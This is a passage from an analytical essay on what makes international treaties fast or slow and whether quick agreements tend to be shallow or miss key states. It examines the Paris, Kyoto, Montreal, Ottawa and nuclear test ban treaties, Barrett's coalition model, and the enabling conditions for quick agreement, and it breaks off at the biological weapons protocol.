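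Their decision also made it safer for others to join. *From here to where?* (Spencer, 2016) explains that states usually wait to see whether enough of their peers will commit, and that a refusal by a major country, traditionally the United States, can make the process fail. This time American diplomats were asking other governments to join quickly. Climate Home News (2016) reported that the Philippine president, Rodrigo Duterte, had said he would ignore the pact but agreed to support it after meeting John Kerry, the US secretary of state.

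Spencer thinks that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, sped up ratification when he saw that other countries were joining. The dates fit this explanation. India opposed putting a ratification deadline in the G20's early September statement, then ratified on 2 October. But India may have had other reasons, and we can't judge from the order of events how much each one mattered.

Barack Obama could join the Paris Agreement without asking the Senate, which Republicans controlled. He treated it as an executive agreement, a form that presidents use for commitments they can carry out under existing law. This was possible because each government must submit a climate plan every five years and report on its progress, but chooses its own emission target and has no legal duty to reach it. Opponents disputed whether a president could do this alone. In *Permanent US ratification of the COP21 agreements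 not a certainty*, the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie considered it nearly certain that Obama would ratify but noted that the limits of his authority were unsettled.

The legal form was probably as important as the joint announcement, since Obama could not have kept his promise if the agreement had needed Senate approval. The agreement could still have taken effect without the United States, but other large emitters would have had to replace the 18 percentage points it contributed to the emissions threshold, and several of them were in no hurry to join.

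Europe was the biggest surprise of the autumn. In April, CAN Europe wrote that the EU could legally ratify either once its own institutions had agreed or after all 28 member states had ratified too. The EU had taken the second route with a 2012 amendment to the Kyoto Protocol. Its institutions took 20 months to approve the amendment, and after 40 months Poland and Italy had still not ratified it. CAN Europe warned that a similar delay would keep the EU out of the Paris Agreement until at least 2019. The EU would then have been only an observer while others voted on the rules, which would have been embarrassing for a self-described leader on climate.

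EU governments chose the first route. Environment ministers approved ratification at a special meeting on 30 September, the European Parliament agreed on 4 October, and the EU submitted its ratification papers the next day. "They said Europe is too complicated to agree quickly," said Miguel Arias Cañete, the EU's climate commissioner, in a statement quoted in Pacific Standard's *The Paris Agreement Is About to Make History*. Those doubts were reasonable, given what had happened to the Kyoto amendment.

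The shortened procedure clearly brought the date forward to November, but it is less clear whether the agreement needed it to take effect in 2016. In September, ExchangeMonitor's *GHG Daily Monitor Vol. 1 No. 174* (2016) calculated that promises from outside the EU would bring the total to 54.87 per cent, just short of the threshold. But *More Countries to Formally Join Paris Agreement Next Week*, by the American environmental group NRDC, listed more promises, which came to almost 72 per cent with the EU and so about 60 per cent without it.

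UN ceremonies probably helped less. On 22 April, 174 states and the EU signed the agreement in New York, a record for a first day, according to tralac's *Record support for advancing Paris Climate Agreement entry into force* (2016). For a second event on 21 September, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon asked leaders to bring their ratifications or publicly promise to join that year. Officials had expected about twenty countries to join, and 31 did. Some, including Brazil and Mexico, had already completed their domestic procedures and only had to hand over the documents. The September event may therefore have brought many ratifications forward by only a few weeks, but the threshold was so close that a few weeks could matter.

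Many governments also wanted to act before the US election on 8 November. Donald Trump had promised to "cancel" the agreement. A country cannot give notice of withdrawal until three years after the agreement takes effect, and must then wait another year to leave, so once it was in force, the United States could not leave for four years. Analysts told Goering (2016), a reporter for the Thomson Reuters Foundation, that Trump's threat had spurred a rush to ratify. Brookings' *The United Nations to bring the Paris climate agreement into force early* (2016) also lists the election among the reasons.

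This explanation is plausible, but most of the evidence comes from analysts, not from the governments that ratified. Governments had another reason to finish by early October, because the next climate conference opened in Marrakech on 7 November, the day before the election. China and the United States had already promised, before Trump secured the Republican nomination, to ratify in 2016. The election probably explains the haste of September and October better than it explains the promises made in spring. Governments that wanted the United States to ratify also had a deadline whoever won, because Obama would leave office in January 2017.

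Hood (2016), in *Climate treaty ratified in race against the clock*, mentions the election and the joint step by China and the United States but considers alarm about climate change the main cause. Alarm may explain why governments wanted a treaty, but not why they ratified this one within ten months, because they were also worried about the climate throughout the years it took the Kyoto Protocol to come into force.

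### Kyoto's seven years

States adopted the Kyoto Protocol in December 1997, and it entered into force in February 2005. It also needed 55 ratifications, but its emissions condition covered only industrial countries. Those that ratified had to account for 55 per cent of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of the group's total and Russia about 17 per cent.

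The Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by industrial countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of the group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. When President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, the other industrial countries accounted for 64 per cent, but only 47 per cent without Russia. Russia could therefore delay the protocol, which took effect three months after Russia ratified it in November 2004. In 2016 Russia again said that it would not rush to catch up with others, but they did not have to wait for it to bring the Paris Agreement into force, because China and the United States had already joined.

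Kyoto was also harder for the United States to accept. It set binding limits for industrial countries but required no reductions from China or India (Weather Underground, 2016). The US Senate had voted 95 to 0 in July 1997 against any treaty on such terms. Paris applied to all countries and let each choose its target, which removed both the objection about China and the need for a Senate vote. The two treaties had similar thresholds for entry into force, so Kyoto took more than six years longer mostly because of what it required of the largest emitters. An agreement that requires less is easier to ratify, though it may also change less of what states do.

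### Late rules and two American exits

The first national pledges were due to start in 2020, so early entry into force did not bring any emission cuts forward. It complicated work on the rulebook, however. Governments had to work out more than 100 rules and procedures, such as how to report emissions, by the first meeting of the parties. They had started in May 2016 and expected to have years, but the meeting now fell in November, in Marrakech. By then, only about half the governments that had negotiated the agreement had joined it and could vote. Some negotiators would have preferred the agreement to take effect in December, after the conference, to avoid the complication.

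In Marrakech the parties opened the meeting and then suspended it to give other countries time to join, an option that the secretariat's lawyers had suggested in April. They adopted most of the rules in December 2018 and the last of them in Glasgow on 13 November 2021. The agreement took effect more than three years early, but its rulebook was complete only after 2020, the year the agreement was originally supposed to start. Even that was sooner than many forecasters expected. The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open (2021) was a 20 per cent chance that governments would finish the rulebook in Glasgow.

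The rush to bind the United States had a limited effect. Trump announced in June 2017 that he would withdraw, but the waiting period kept the United States formally in the agreement until 4 November 2020, the day after the next presidential election. Supporters of the early start had hoped for this delay, but a president who opposed the agreement could still ignore his country's target without leaving. Brookings had warned before the 2016 election that Trump could effectively nullify American participation by abolishing the Environmental Protection Agency.

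Joe Biden applied to rejoin on 20 January 2021, his first day in office. This surprised few people, and the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will the U.S. rejoin the Paris Climate Agreement?* (2020) was 23 January. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, after the three-year bar on giving notice had expired, so the United States was out a year later. Obama had joined on his own authority, and his successors could leave and return just as easily.

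No other country has followed the United States in leaving the agreement. In August 2026, 194 of the climate convention's 198 parties were also parties to the agreement, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, and the United States was one of the four that were not.

Governments' pledges have improved but still fall short of the agreement's goal of keeping warming well below 2 degrees Celsius. In 2016 UNEP estimated that the pledges, even if carried out in full, would lead to warming of between 2.9 and 3.4 degrees this century. Its 2025 estimate was between 2.3 and 2.5 degrees with full implementation and 2.8 under existing policies. The agreement has no penalty for governments that miss their targets, and some may well miss them. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave the EU a 20 per cent chance of meeting its targets when the question *Will the European Union meet its 2030 targets*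 (Anthony, 2017) closed in March 2025.

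## Are fast agreements shallow, or missing the states that matter?

The things that made the last two treaties quick also limited what they could do. Governments could easily accept the Paris Agreement because each chose its own emission target, and the landmine ban moved fast because no single government could veto the text in Oslo, so its supporters could refuse the American requests for exceptions and go ahead without the United States. A sceptic can turn this into a general argument:

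1. A state agrees quickly only to terms that cost it little.
2. If the terms are costly, the states that would have to change most stay out.
3. A fast treaty is therefore either shallow or short of key members.
4. So the speed of past treaties tells us little about how soon states will agree on a problem that is costly to solve.

The argument also assumes that terms change little if they cost little to meet. This is often true, but many users of CFCs looked for cheap ways to do without them only after governments had promised to cut the supply. The ozone treaty may therefore have changed a great deal at little cost.

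### What states would have done anyway

A treaty's depth is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. This definition comes from Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (1996). They would have preferred to measure how much of the benefit of perfect cooperation a treaty captures, but thought this too hard to estimate.

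Their simpler definition is hard to apply too, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the treaty. They suggest comparing the treaty's terms with conditions at the time of signing or with the trend before it, and admit that both methods are crude.

CFC production shows how much the choice of trend matters. World production of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.5 per cent a year between 1974 and 1982, then grew by 6.2 per cent a year between 1983 and 1987, according to *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003). The 1987 protocol required industrial countries to halve their CFCs by 1998. If the recent growth had continued, production in 1998 would have been about double its 1986 level, and a limit of half that level would have removed three-quarters of it. If the earlier decline had resumed,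 production would have fallen by about a third without a treaty, and the limit would have removed less than a quarter of what remained.

The prospect of a treaty may have distorted the recent trend, which otherwise seems the natural baseline. Governments were likely to set limits as a percentage of past production, so a producer who expected this had a reason to make more CFCs beforehand. Auffhammer and colleagues tested for this by estimating how American production and production elsewhere responded to each other, and whether those responses changed once talks on binding limits began. They found signs of strategic production that raised the world total. The evidence is thin, since the study has only five years of data from the negotiating period and treats all other producers as a single player, but it means that a baseline drawn from the growth of the 1980s may exaggerate the treaty's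 depth.

The same treaty can also be deep for one party and shallow for another. In 1983 the United States proposed that other countries copy its 1978 ban on most CFC aerosols. Sunstein (2007) points out that this would have burdened those countries at little or no additional expense to Americans. Militello (2019), in *The Battle of Montreal*, argues that the protocol itself imposed on the world a level of protection that American law already required. This goes too far, because halving CFC use also affected refrigerators, foam and solvents, which the aerosol ban did not cover. But the protocol probably required a bigger change from Britain, which had opposed even an aerosol ban, than from the United States.

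### Do states keep their promises because the promises are easy?

In the early 1990s the legal scholars Abram and Antonia Chayes argued that states generally comply with treaties and that punishment has little to do with it. They thought violations usually came from vague wording, a lack of means to comply, or social and economic changes beyond the government's control. They recommended better ways to settle disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness, so that a government tempted to cheat would expect others to notice.

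Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is high but think the Chayeses misread it. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She finds few mistakes at concerts in two districts, although one has cut its rehearsals by 75 per cent, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra that rehearses less may have switched from Mahler to easier pieces by Haydn. States also choose what to attempt, and they seldom spend years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

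Downs and colleagues model two countries with 100 per cent tariffs on each other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each can gain more for a while by cheating. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. With the numbers they chose, a threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5 per cent, but no threat, even to end cooperation for good, can protect a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

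Their arms control examples mostly fit the argument. The first agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers at about the existing level. SALT II would have let the two countries increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and Japan violated it systematically. In trade and European integration, by contrast, governments strengthened enforcement as they made the rules more demanding.

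Downs and colleagues acknowledge that the treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals near the end of the Cold War were exceptions, since they were deep but had no provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system then disappeared, so nobody can say how it would have behaved without the treaties. This is a fair point, but it also weakens their own case, because showing that a treaty was shallow requires estimating what a state would have done without it.

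The Chayeses objected to relying on punishment because treaties rarely authorise sanctions, states rarely use the ones they have, and sanctions probably don't work well anyway. But as *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) explains, a threat can work without being carried out, because states keep a rule if they believe they will suffer for breaking it. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, which the parties never had to impose, may have worked this way. The illegal production of CFC-11 in China fits the Chayeses' account better, since emissions fell after scientists exposed them.

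Studies of who joins treaties give the sceptic some support. Spilker and Koubi found that precise obligations and strong enforcement deter ratification, which suggests that members of a demanding treaty are disproportionately states that find it easy to obey. If so, comparing them with non-members will exaggerate what the treaty achieved. But demanding terms do not always have this effect. In *Why cooperate?*, Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003) studied countries' decisions on whether to ratify the Montreal Protocol, using a method that allows one country's choice to depend on others' choices. They rejected free riding, or enjoying the benefit of other countries' cuts without making any, as an explanation for those decisions.

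### A treaty that no one can enforce

No court can force a state to join a treaty. The economist Barrett (1994) modeled treaties that have to survive without outside enforcement and concluded that they can achieve little when many countries share a resource. His 1998 version of the model requires only simple arithmetic.

Suppose five identical countries each decide whether to cut pollution. Each cut costs the country that makes it 4 and brings a benefit of 3 to every country, including that one. No country will cut alone, because it would lose 1 overall. If all five cut, each receives 15 at a cost of 4, for a net gain of 11 per country and 55 in total.

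In this example, only two countries will sign a treaty. Each receives 6 and pays 4, so it gains 2. If either left, the other would stop cutting too and both would get nothing, so both stay. A third country already receives 6 for free. If it joined, it would receive 9 and pay 4, for a gain of 5, so it stays out. The five countries gain 22 in total, two-fifths of what they could have gained.

We can now change the cost and leave everything else alone.

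| Cost of cutting | Total gain with no treaty | Total gain if all five cut | Countries that join | Total gain with the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 65 | 65 | none needed | 65 |
| 4 | 0 | 55 | 2 | 22 |
| 13 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 |

When it costs each country 13 to cut, four countries would each pay 13 for a benefit of only 12, so they would give up if the fifth left. Every country knows that leaving would end the treaty, so all five join, but each gains only 2. Barrett gives a more extreme example in which 150 countries each pay 149 for benefits worth 150. He concludes that nearly all the world's countries can sustain full cooperation only when the total gain from it is small.

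This does not prove that broad treaties are shallow. When the cost of cutting is 13, the treaty is deep, because all five countries do something they would not otherwise have done, but the benefit barely exceeds the cost. When the cost is 2, every country would cut in its own interest without a treaty, so a treaty would be shallow even though the cuts are very valuable. Barrett thinks industrial countries were in this second position with ozone, because a ban was worth so much more than it cost that each would have wanted one even if no other country acted.

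The model also bears on the dispute about compliance. Barrett's version assumes that all states keep their promises, as the Chayeses said they generally do, but the treaty in the example still gets only two members. Under international law, states are expected to keep their promises, but they can choose not to join a treaty.

Barrett's result depends on strong assumptions, such as that all countries are identical. Karp and Simon (2012) object that economists based their pessimistic consensus on particular examples. Using a more general method, they found conditions under which many countries join even when the potential gains are large, and under which cheaper cuts attract more members. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2022) drops the assumption that members cooperate fully. In its model, a small coalition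 can grow large over time, though there is a trade-off between narrow, deep, long-lived agreements and broad, shallow ones. Barrett's result therefore supports the claim that free riding can ruin a treaty more strongly than the claim that it must.

### Trade limits and payments

In the example with a cost of 4, once two countries have signed, each of the other three would lose exactly 1 by joining. If the members threaten to restrict trade with outsiders, and each outsider would lose more than 1 from the restriction, all three will join and the total gain will rise from 22 to 55. The members must be willing to carry out the threat, even though they never have to.

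This is hard to arrange, because a country that stops trading with another usually also hurts itself. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that trade restrictions strong enough to work may lack credibility and legitimacy. Members of the Montreal Protocol, however, had their own reasons to restrict trade in CFCs. Sunstein quotes a warning from DuPont that other manufacturers might move production to countries outside the agreement. Restricting imports from those countries would protect companies at home, so the threat to do so was easy to believe. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, lists credible sanctions among the reasons for the protocol's success. The Kyoto Protocol had no similar way to discourage countries from staying out.

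Payments can also bring countries in. A third country's cut is worth 3 to each of the two members, so together they could pay it a little over 1 to join and still be much better off. But if the countries are identical, each would rather receive the money than pay it, and some may hold out for an offer. Payments are easier to arrange when countries clearly differ. Rich countries had their own reasons to ban CFCs and many poor ones did not, which made it fairly obvious who should finance the Multilateral Fund.

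States decide whether to join an agreement by comparing joining with staying out. Members can influence both options by paying states that join and restricting trade with those that don't. This weakens the claim that demanding terms drive away the states that would have to change most.

### Would CFC emissions have fallen without the treaty?

The best-known evidence that the Montreal Protocol was shallow comes from two papers by the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (1994) and *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997). Murdoch and Sandler asked whether countries had reduced their emissions in the late 1980s as each would have done on its own. Everyone benefits from the ozone layer, whoever pays to protect it. If each country had paid only for the protection it wanted for itself, richer countries should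 have made larger cuts.

The data seemed to support this. In the 1994 paper, national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation in emission cuts. Murdoch and Sandler concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting separately, and that the treaty might be "more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". Downs and colleagues relied on this work when they called the protocol shallow, and added that most of the cuts came before ratification.

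But a treaty could have produced the same pattern. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, so richer countries would have cut more whether they acted because of the treaty or for their own reasons.

The data were also questionable. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates that the World Resources Institute had used to fill gaps when compiling the data. The resulting figures showed larger cuts than countries reported to UNEP, and the estimation method seemed to create an artificial link between income and emission cuts. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UNEP figures, the steady relationship with income disappeared.

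Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that governments had to act on the information available at the time, which was the institute's data. This is a reasonable defence of using the data to study what governments believed when they made decisions, but it doesn't help us determine how far emissions actually fell.

Another weakness is timing, since cuts made before a treaty takes effect may still be a response to it. CFC production was growing until 1987, and from September of that year companies knew that limits were coming. A manufacturer that switched to a substitute in 1988, before the protocol was in force, probably would not have done so without it.

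Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared CFC emissions under the protocol with the emissions they would expect if countries had acted separately, and concluded that the protocol made a real difference. That comparison also depends on an estimate of what would have happened, so it isn't conclusive. The claim that the 1987 limits merely recorded what countries already intended is plausible for some countries, but Murdoch and Sandler's statistics no longer support it strongly. Those statistics also concern only the early cuts, so they provide little evidence about the complete phase-out that the parties agreed to in 1990 and 1992.

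### What the United States expected to gain and pay

Reagan administration officials disagreed about the treaty in 1987, with the Office of Management and Budget sceptical of strict controls and the EPA in favour. In May, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), a paper for the White House, called the costs of doing nothing "potentially enormous" on the basis of the EPA's risk assessment. According to Sunstein, a cost-benefit analysis settled the disagreement by suggesting that controls would cost far less than officials had thought and bring far greater benefits. The Senate had already voted 80 to 2 to ask the president for strong action.

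EPA head Lee Thomas predicted in December 1987 that the treaty would prevent 3 million cancer deaths in the United States by 2075, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*. He was announcing the rules to implement the treaty, so he had a reason to emphasise its benefits.

Estimates of the cost of phasing out CFCs varied widely. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) put a complete phase-out at about $2.0 billion a year in the United States and $6.3 billion worldwide, in 1990 dollars. It assumed that replacement chemicals would cost two to three times as much as CFCs. *The High Cost Of Cool*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington group that opposes much government regulation, estimated $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over ten years for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone, or roughly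 $4 billion to $10 billion a year.

Even the highest of these figures makes the treaty look like good value. If the United States had paid $2 billion every year from 1987 to 2075, it would have spent about $59,000 for each death Thomas expected to prevent. At $10 billion a year, it would have spent about $290,000. Both calculations probably overstate the cost, because most users eventually found they didn't need the expensive replacement chemicals. They also compare the cost of a complete phase-out with the benefit of a smaller cut. But many of the deaths lay decades in the future, and economists usually give distant benefits less weight.

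These estimates help explain why the United States wanted a treaty. They don't show that it would have made the same cuts alone, because Thomas's figure assumed that other countries would carry out the treaty too.

### How the four treaties compare

The table measures speed as the time from the start of formal talks to entry into force. The entries for depth are judgements, since nobody has measured depth in the same way for all four agreements.

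| Treaty | Speed | Depth | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 2.1 years | modest and disputed in 1987; deep after 1990 and 1992 | main CFC producers from the start; now 198 parties |
| Ottawa Convention | 2.4 years | total ban; deep for parties that used or stored mines, shallow for the rest | 162 parties, without the United States, Russia or China |
| Paris Agreement | 4.9 years | shallow in its legal duties; effect on emissions uncertain | 194 parties; the United States has left |
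| Chemical Weapons Convention | 17.1 years | deep: destruction of all stocks, with inspections | 193 parties; Israel, Egypt and North Korea are outside |

The claim that states agree quickly only to terms that demand little of them fits these cases fairly well. The slowest treaty was the one with the most intrusive inspections, and the Paris Agreement was easy to accept because it left the size of the cuts to each government. A total ban on landmines is a demanding commitment, but it demanded less of many of the states that accepted it, because they had few mines or had decided that mines were of little military use. Five European states left the ban in 2025 and 2026, when the threat from Russia made it harder for them to give up mines.

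The claim that demanding terms drive away the states that would have to change most holds for landmines and for the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States rejected, but not for chemical weapons. The United States and Russia had the largest stockpiles, and both joined the treaty and destroyed them. This changed American policy less than it seems, because Congress had already ordered the army to destroy its old chemical weapons. But President Bush also gave up the reserve that his government had wanted to keep, which it probably would not have done without the negotiations.

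When first agreed, the three faster treaties mostly fit the conclusion that a fast treaty is either shallow or short of key members. The 1987 ozone limits were modest, the landmine ban lacked the largest military powers, and the Paris Agreement did not dictate emission cuts. But within about five years of signing the ozone treaty, industrial countries had agreed to end CFC use altogether, and every country eventually joined. Four famous treaties are too few to establish a rule, but the ozone treaty shows that a fast agreement does not have to stay shallow.

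That exception also weakens the argument that we can learn nothing about hard problems from the speed of an agreement. The search for CFC substitutes showed that a problem can look hard when negotiations begin and become much easier once governments commit to a first step. This will not happen with every problem. For example, a government that valued chemical weapons as a deterrent would not have given them up because of cheaper substitutes if it still feared an enemy's stockpile.

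### Shallow at first, or shallow for good?

We can't tell from a treaty's first limits alone whether it will stay shallow, so it helps to look at how its members can change them. According to UNEP's *Report of the Panel for Economic Assessment* (1989), Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol directs the parties to reassess the control measures. If the evidence supported stricter limits, the parties could then adopt them through the adjustment procedure. A country could not easily escape those limits by leaving, because outsiders already faced trade restrictions.

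Downs and colleagues predict that punishments must become stronger as rules become stricter, because the temptation to cheat grows. The ozone treaty fits this only in part. Its parties tightened the limits sharply without a comparable increase in sanctions, and instead added money for developing countries. Cheaper alternatives probably also reduced the temptation to cheat. A treaty that gets stricter while compliance gets more expensive would be a better test.

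The Paris Agreement requires countries to submit new national plans every five years but does little to make those plans stricter, because the other parties cannot impose a target on a country, even by vote. The pledges have improved since 2016, but some of this improvement may come from cheaper technology that governments would have adopted anyway.

The landmine ban has a different problem because its central rule is already absolute, so it can achieve more only by gaining members or improving compliance. For states outside the treaty, the main drawback of joining is military, and the treaty provides neither money nor protection from a neighbour that keeps its mines. However quickly the original supporters agreed, these states have little reason to join unless their security improves or they come to see mines as useless.

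## What the fast agreements had in common, checked against slow ones

The ozone treaty became strict within five years, partly because CFC users found cheap alternatives and rich countries paid poor ones to take part. Commentators often pick out an enabling condition like these, meaning a circumstance said to make quick agreement possible, and infer that the next treaty will come quickly if the same condition holds. To find out whether a condition helped, we have to check whether it was also present in slow and failed negotiations.

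### Ten conditions

Ten conditions recur in explanations of quick treaties. Most are so vague that they could fit almost any negotiation, so the definitions below turn each one into a yes-or-no question about the situation when states adopted the text or, if they never did, when the talks stalled.

| Condition | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Visible harm or recent shock | in the previous five years, an event or injury that the public could see had drawn wide attention to the problem |
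| Agreed science | the main governments' own scientists agreed on what causes the harm |
| Cheap substitute | those who had to stop could already get most of what they wanted in another way, at a cost they would accept |
| Few producers | five or fewer parties (counting the European Community as one) accounted for at least three-quarters of the activity |
| Industry support | the main companies or armed services affected had publicly accepted controls |
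| Committed leading state | a minister or head of government had made the treaty a priority and put officials to work on it |
| Fixed deadline | the negotiating states or their host had named a date for finishing the text |
| Forum without vetoes | one state's objection could not prevent adoption |
| Attainable threshold | the states that supported the text were enough to bring it into force |
| Payments to the reluctant | states had set up a fund or promised a sum for countries that might otherwise stay out |

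A treaty counts as fast here if it took effect within five years of the start of formal talks. The Montreal Protocol, the Ottawa Convention and the Paris Agreement qualify. The Chemical Weapons Convention took seventeen years, so it counts as slow despite its reputation.

### Why successes alone can't tell us what matters

Suppose someone studies three fast treaties and finds that each had a deadline. This doesn't show that deadlines speed up negotiations, because every slow treaty may have had one too. To find out whether a condition is associated with speed, we need to compare how often it occurs among fast treaties and among slow ones. Social scientists call the mistake of studying only the fast treaties selecting on the dependent variable, because the researcher has chosen the cases by their outcome.

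A condition that all fast treaties meet is more useful for forecasting when fewer slow treaties meet it. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 of 100 treaties are fast and all 20 meet a condition. If 64 of the 80 slow treaties also meet it, then 84 treaties do, and only 24 per cent of those are fast. A forecaster who learned that a treaty met the condition should raise the chance that it would be fast from 20 per cent to 24. If only 16 of the slow treaties met the condition, the chance would rise to 56 per cent. Someone who looked only at the 20 fast treaties could not tell which case applied.

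Fast cases can still show that a condition isn't necessary for agreement. States agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987 but set up its fund for developing countries only in 1990, so they can agree on a first text without such a fund.

### The Partial Test Ban of 1963

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere. In 1954 fallout from an American test reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and radiation contributed to one crew member's death, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that such tests harmed anyone's health, although its internal studies raised doubts.

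In the summer of 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret nuclear test. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on a complete test ban that October.

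Underground tests held up the talks for years. A small underground test looks much like an earthquake on a seismograph, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites, at first about twenty times a year. The Soviet Union offered about three inspections, then none, then two or three again. TIME reported that the Soviet delegation walked out of the Geneva talks in January 1962 after 353 meetings.

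Expectations in 1963 are unusually well documented. On 8 May, President Kennedy told a press conference that he was not hopeful about an agreement with the Soviet Union, and that without one soon "the genie is out of the bottle" (NZPA-Reuter's *Kennedy Gloomy On Test Ban*). A month later he announced high-level talks in Moscow. *Almost A Nuclear Summit* (1963), an editorial in the New Zealand newspaper The Press, called Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's endorsement of the idea "surprising".

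On 15 July Khrushchev met the American and British envoys, Averell Harriman and Lord Hailsham, and withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. The envoys saw no use in arguing, according to Harriman's telegram, quoted in the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. They said their governments would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, without inspections, as a first step. The negotiators had a text by 25 July. According to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the negotiations took twelve days, and leaving out underground tests removed the need for the inspections that worried Moscow. The treaty took effect on 10 October.

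Kennedy's gloom in May was therefore partly justified. The two sides had spent years discussing a complete ban, and they never agreed on one. They surprised people by settling for a ban on tests in these three environments. The United States had already suggested this in 1959, 1961 and 1962, and Khrushchev had rejected it until the late spring of 1963. The Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* dates his change of position to 2 July.

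Burr and Montford describe several possible reasons for the change. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments. Khrushchev admired a conciliatory speech that Kennedy gave in June. He was also in a bitter quarrel with China, and Harriman thought he wanted to isolate the Chinese as the only people refusing to cooperate. All three probably helped, but the documents don't show which was decisive.

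The limited ban also required little of the two superpowers. They could still develop weapons by testing underground. This was more expensive, but Burr and Montford say the treaty made it routine. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere, but they could not delay the treaty because only the three original governments had to ratify it.

The twelve days make the treaty seem faster than it was. Counting from October 1958, it took three weeks less than five years, so it only just qualifies as fast.

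### Nuclear accidents: five months after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, and monitoring stations in Sweden detected the fallout before the Soviet government announced the accident. Exactly five months later, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted a convention on early notification at a special session. According to the IAEA's summary, a state that has a nuclear accident with possible consequences abroad must report the accident's time, place and nature to the IAEA and, directly or through the agency, to the countries affected.

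The notification convention took effect on 27 October 1986, much faster than any other treaty discussed here, mostly because its threshold for entry into force was low. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), it required only three states to consent and then a thirty-day wait, and three states consented on the day it opened for signature. If the Ottawa Convention had needed only three ratifications, it too would have reached its threshold on the day it opened for signature. The notification convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

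The early notification treaty that followed Chernobyl required little of governments. None had to close a reactor or admit an inspector. States mainly gave up the option of keeping an accident quiet, and Chernobyl had just shown that fallout would reveal one anyway. Mikhail Gorbachev had himself called for an early warning system within three weeks of the explosion, so the government with the most to be embarrassed about supported the treaty. The case is good evidence that a disaster can produce a modest agreement within months, but much weaker evidence about whether it can produce a demanding one.

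### A complete test ban, adopted but not in force

In January 1994, governments began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which also covers the underground tests that Kennedy and Khrushchev had set aside. They met in the Conference on Disarmament, where a single state can block a decision, and aimed to finish in 1996. Talks ended on 9 August 1996 without unanimity, with India the main objector. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a federation of doctors who campaign against nuclear weapons, calls this ending unusual because such treaties had normally passed in the conference itself.

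The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty took 2.7 years to negotiate, less than the Paris Agreement. But it cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and nine had not done so by September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed without ratifying, India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither, and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Tonga's ratification in August 2026 brought the total to 179, more than four times the number the landmine ban needed to take effect.

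The vote in New York therefore bypassed India's veto over the text, but the text gave India and 43 other countries a veto over the treaty's entry into force. Governments required all 44 to ratify because a nuclear power that gives up testing wants its rivals to be bound too. The negotiators of the landmine ban accepted the risk of binding some countries without their rivals, and their treaty took effect without the countries with the largest armies.

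States have largely behaved as if the test ban were in force. The head of the treaty's organisation told the General Assembly there had been fewer than twelve nuclear explosions in the past three decades, out of more than 2,000 since 1945. But in late 2025 the United States and Russia threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny.

### The biological weapons protocol

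The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but has no system for checking that its members obey. In 1994 they set up a group to write one, and talks began the next year. In April 2001 the group's chairman proposed a compromise text. Tucker, in *The Fifth Review Conference of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BWC)*, lists its main elements:

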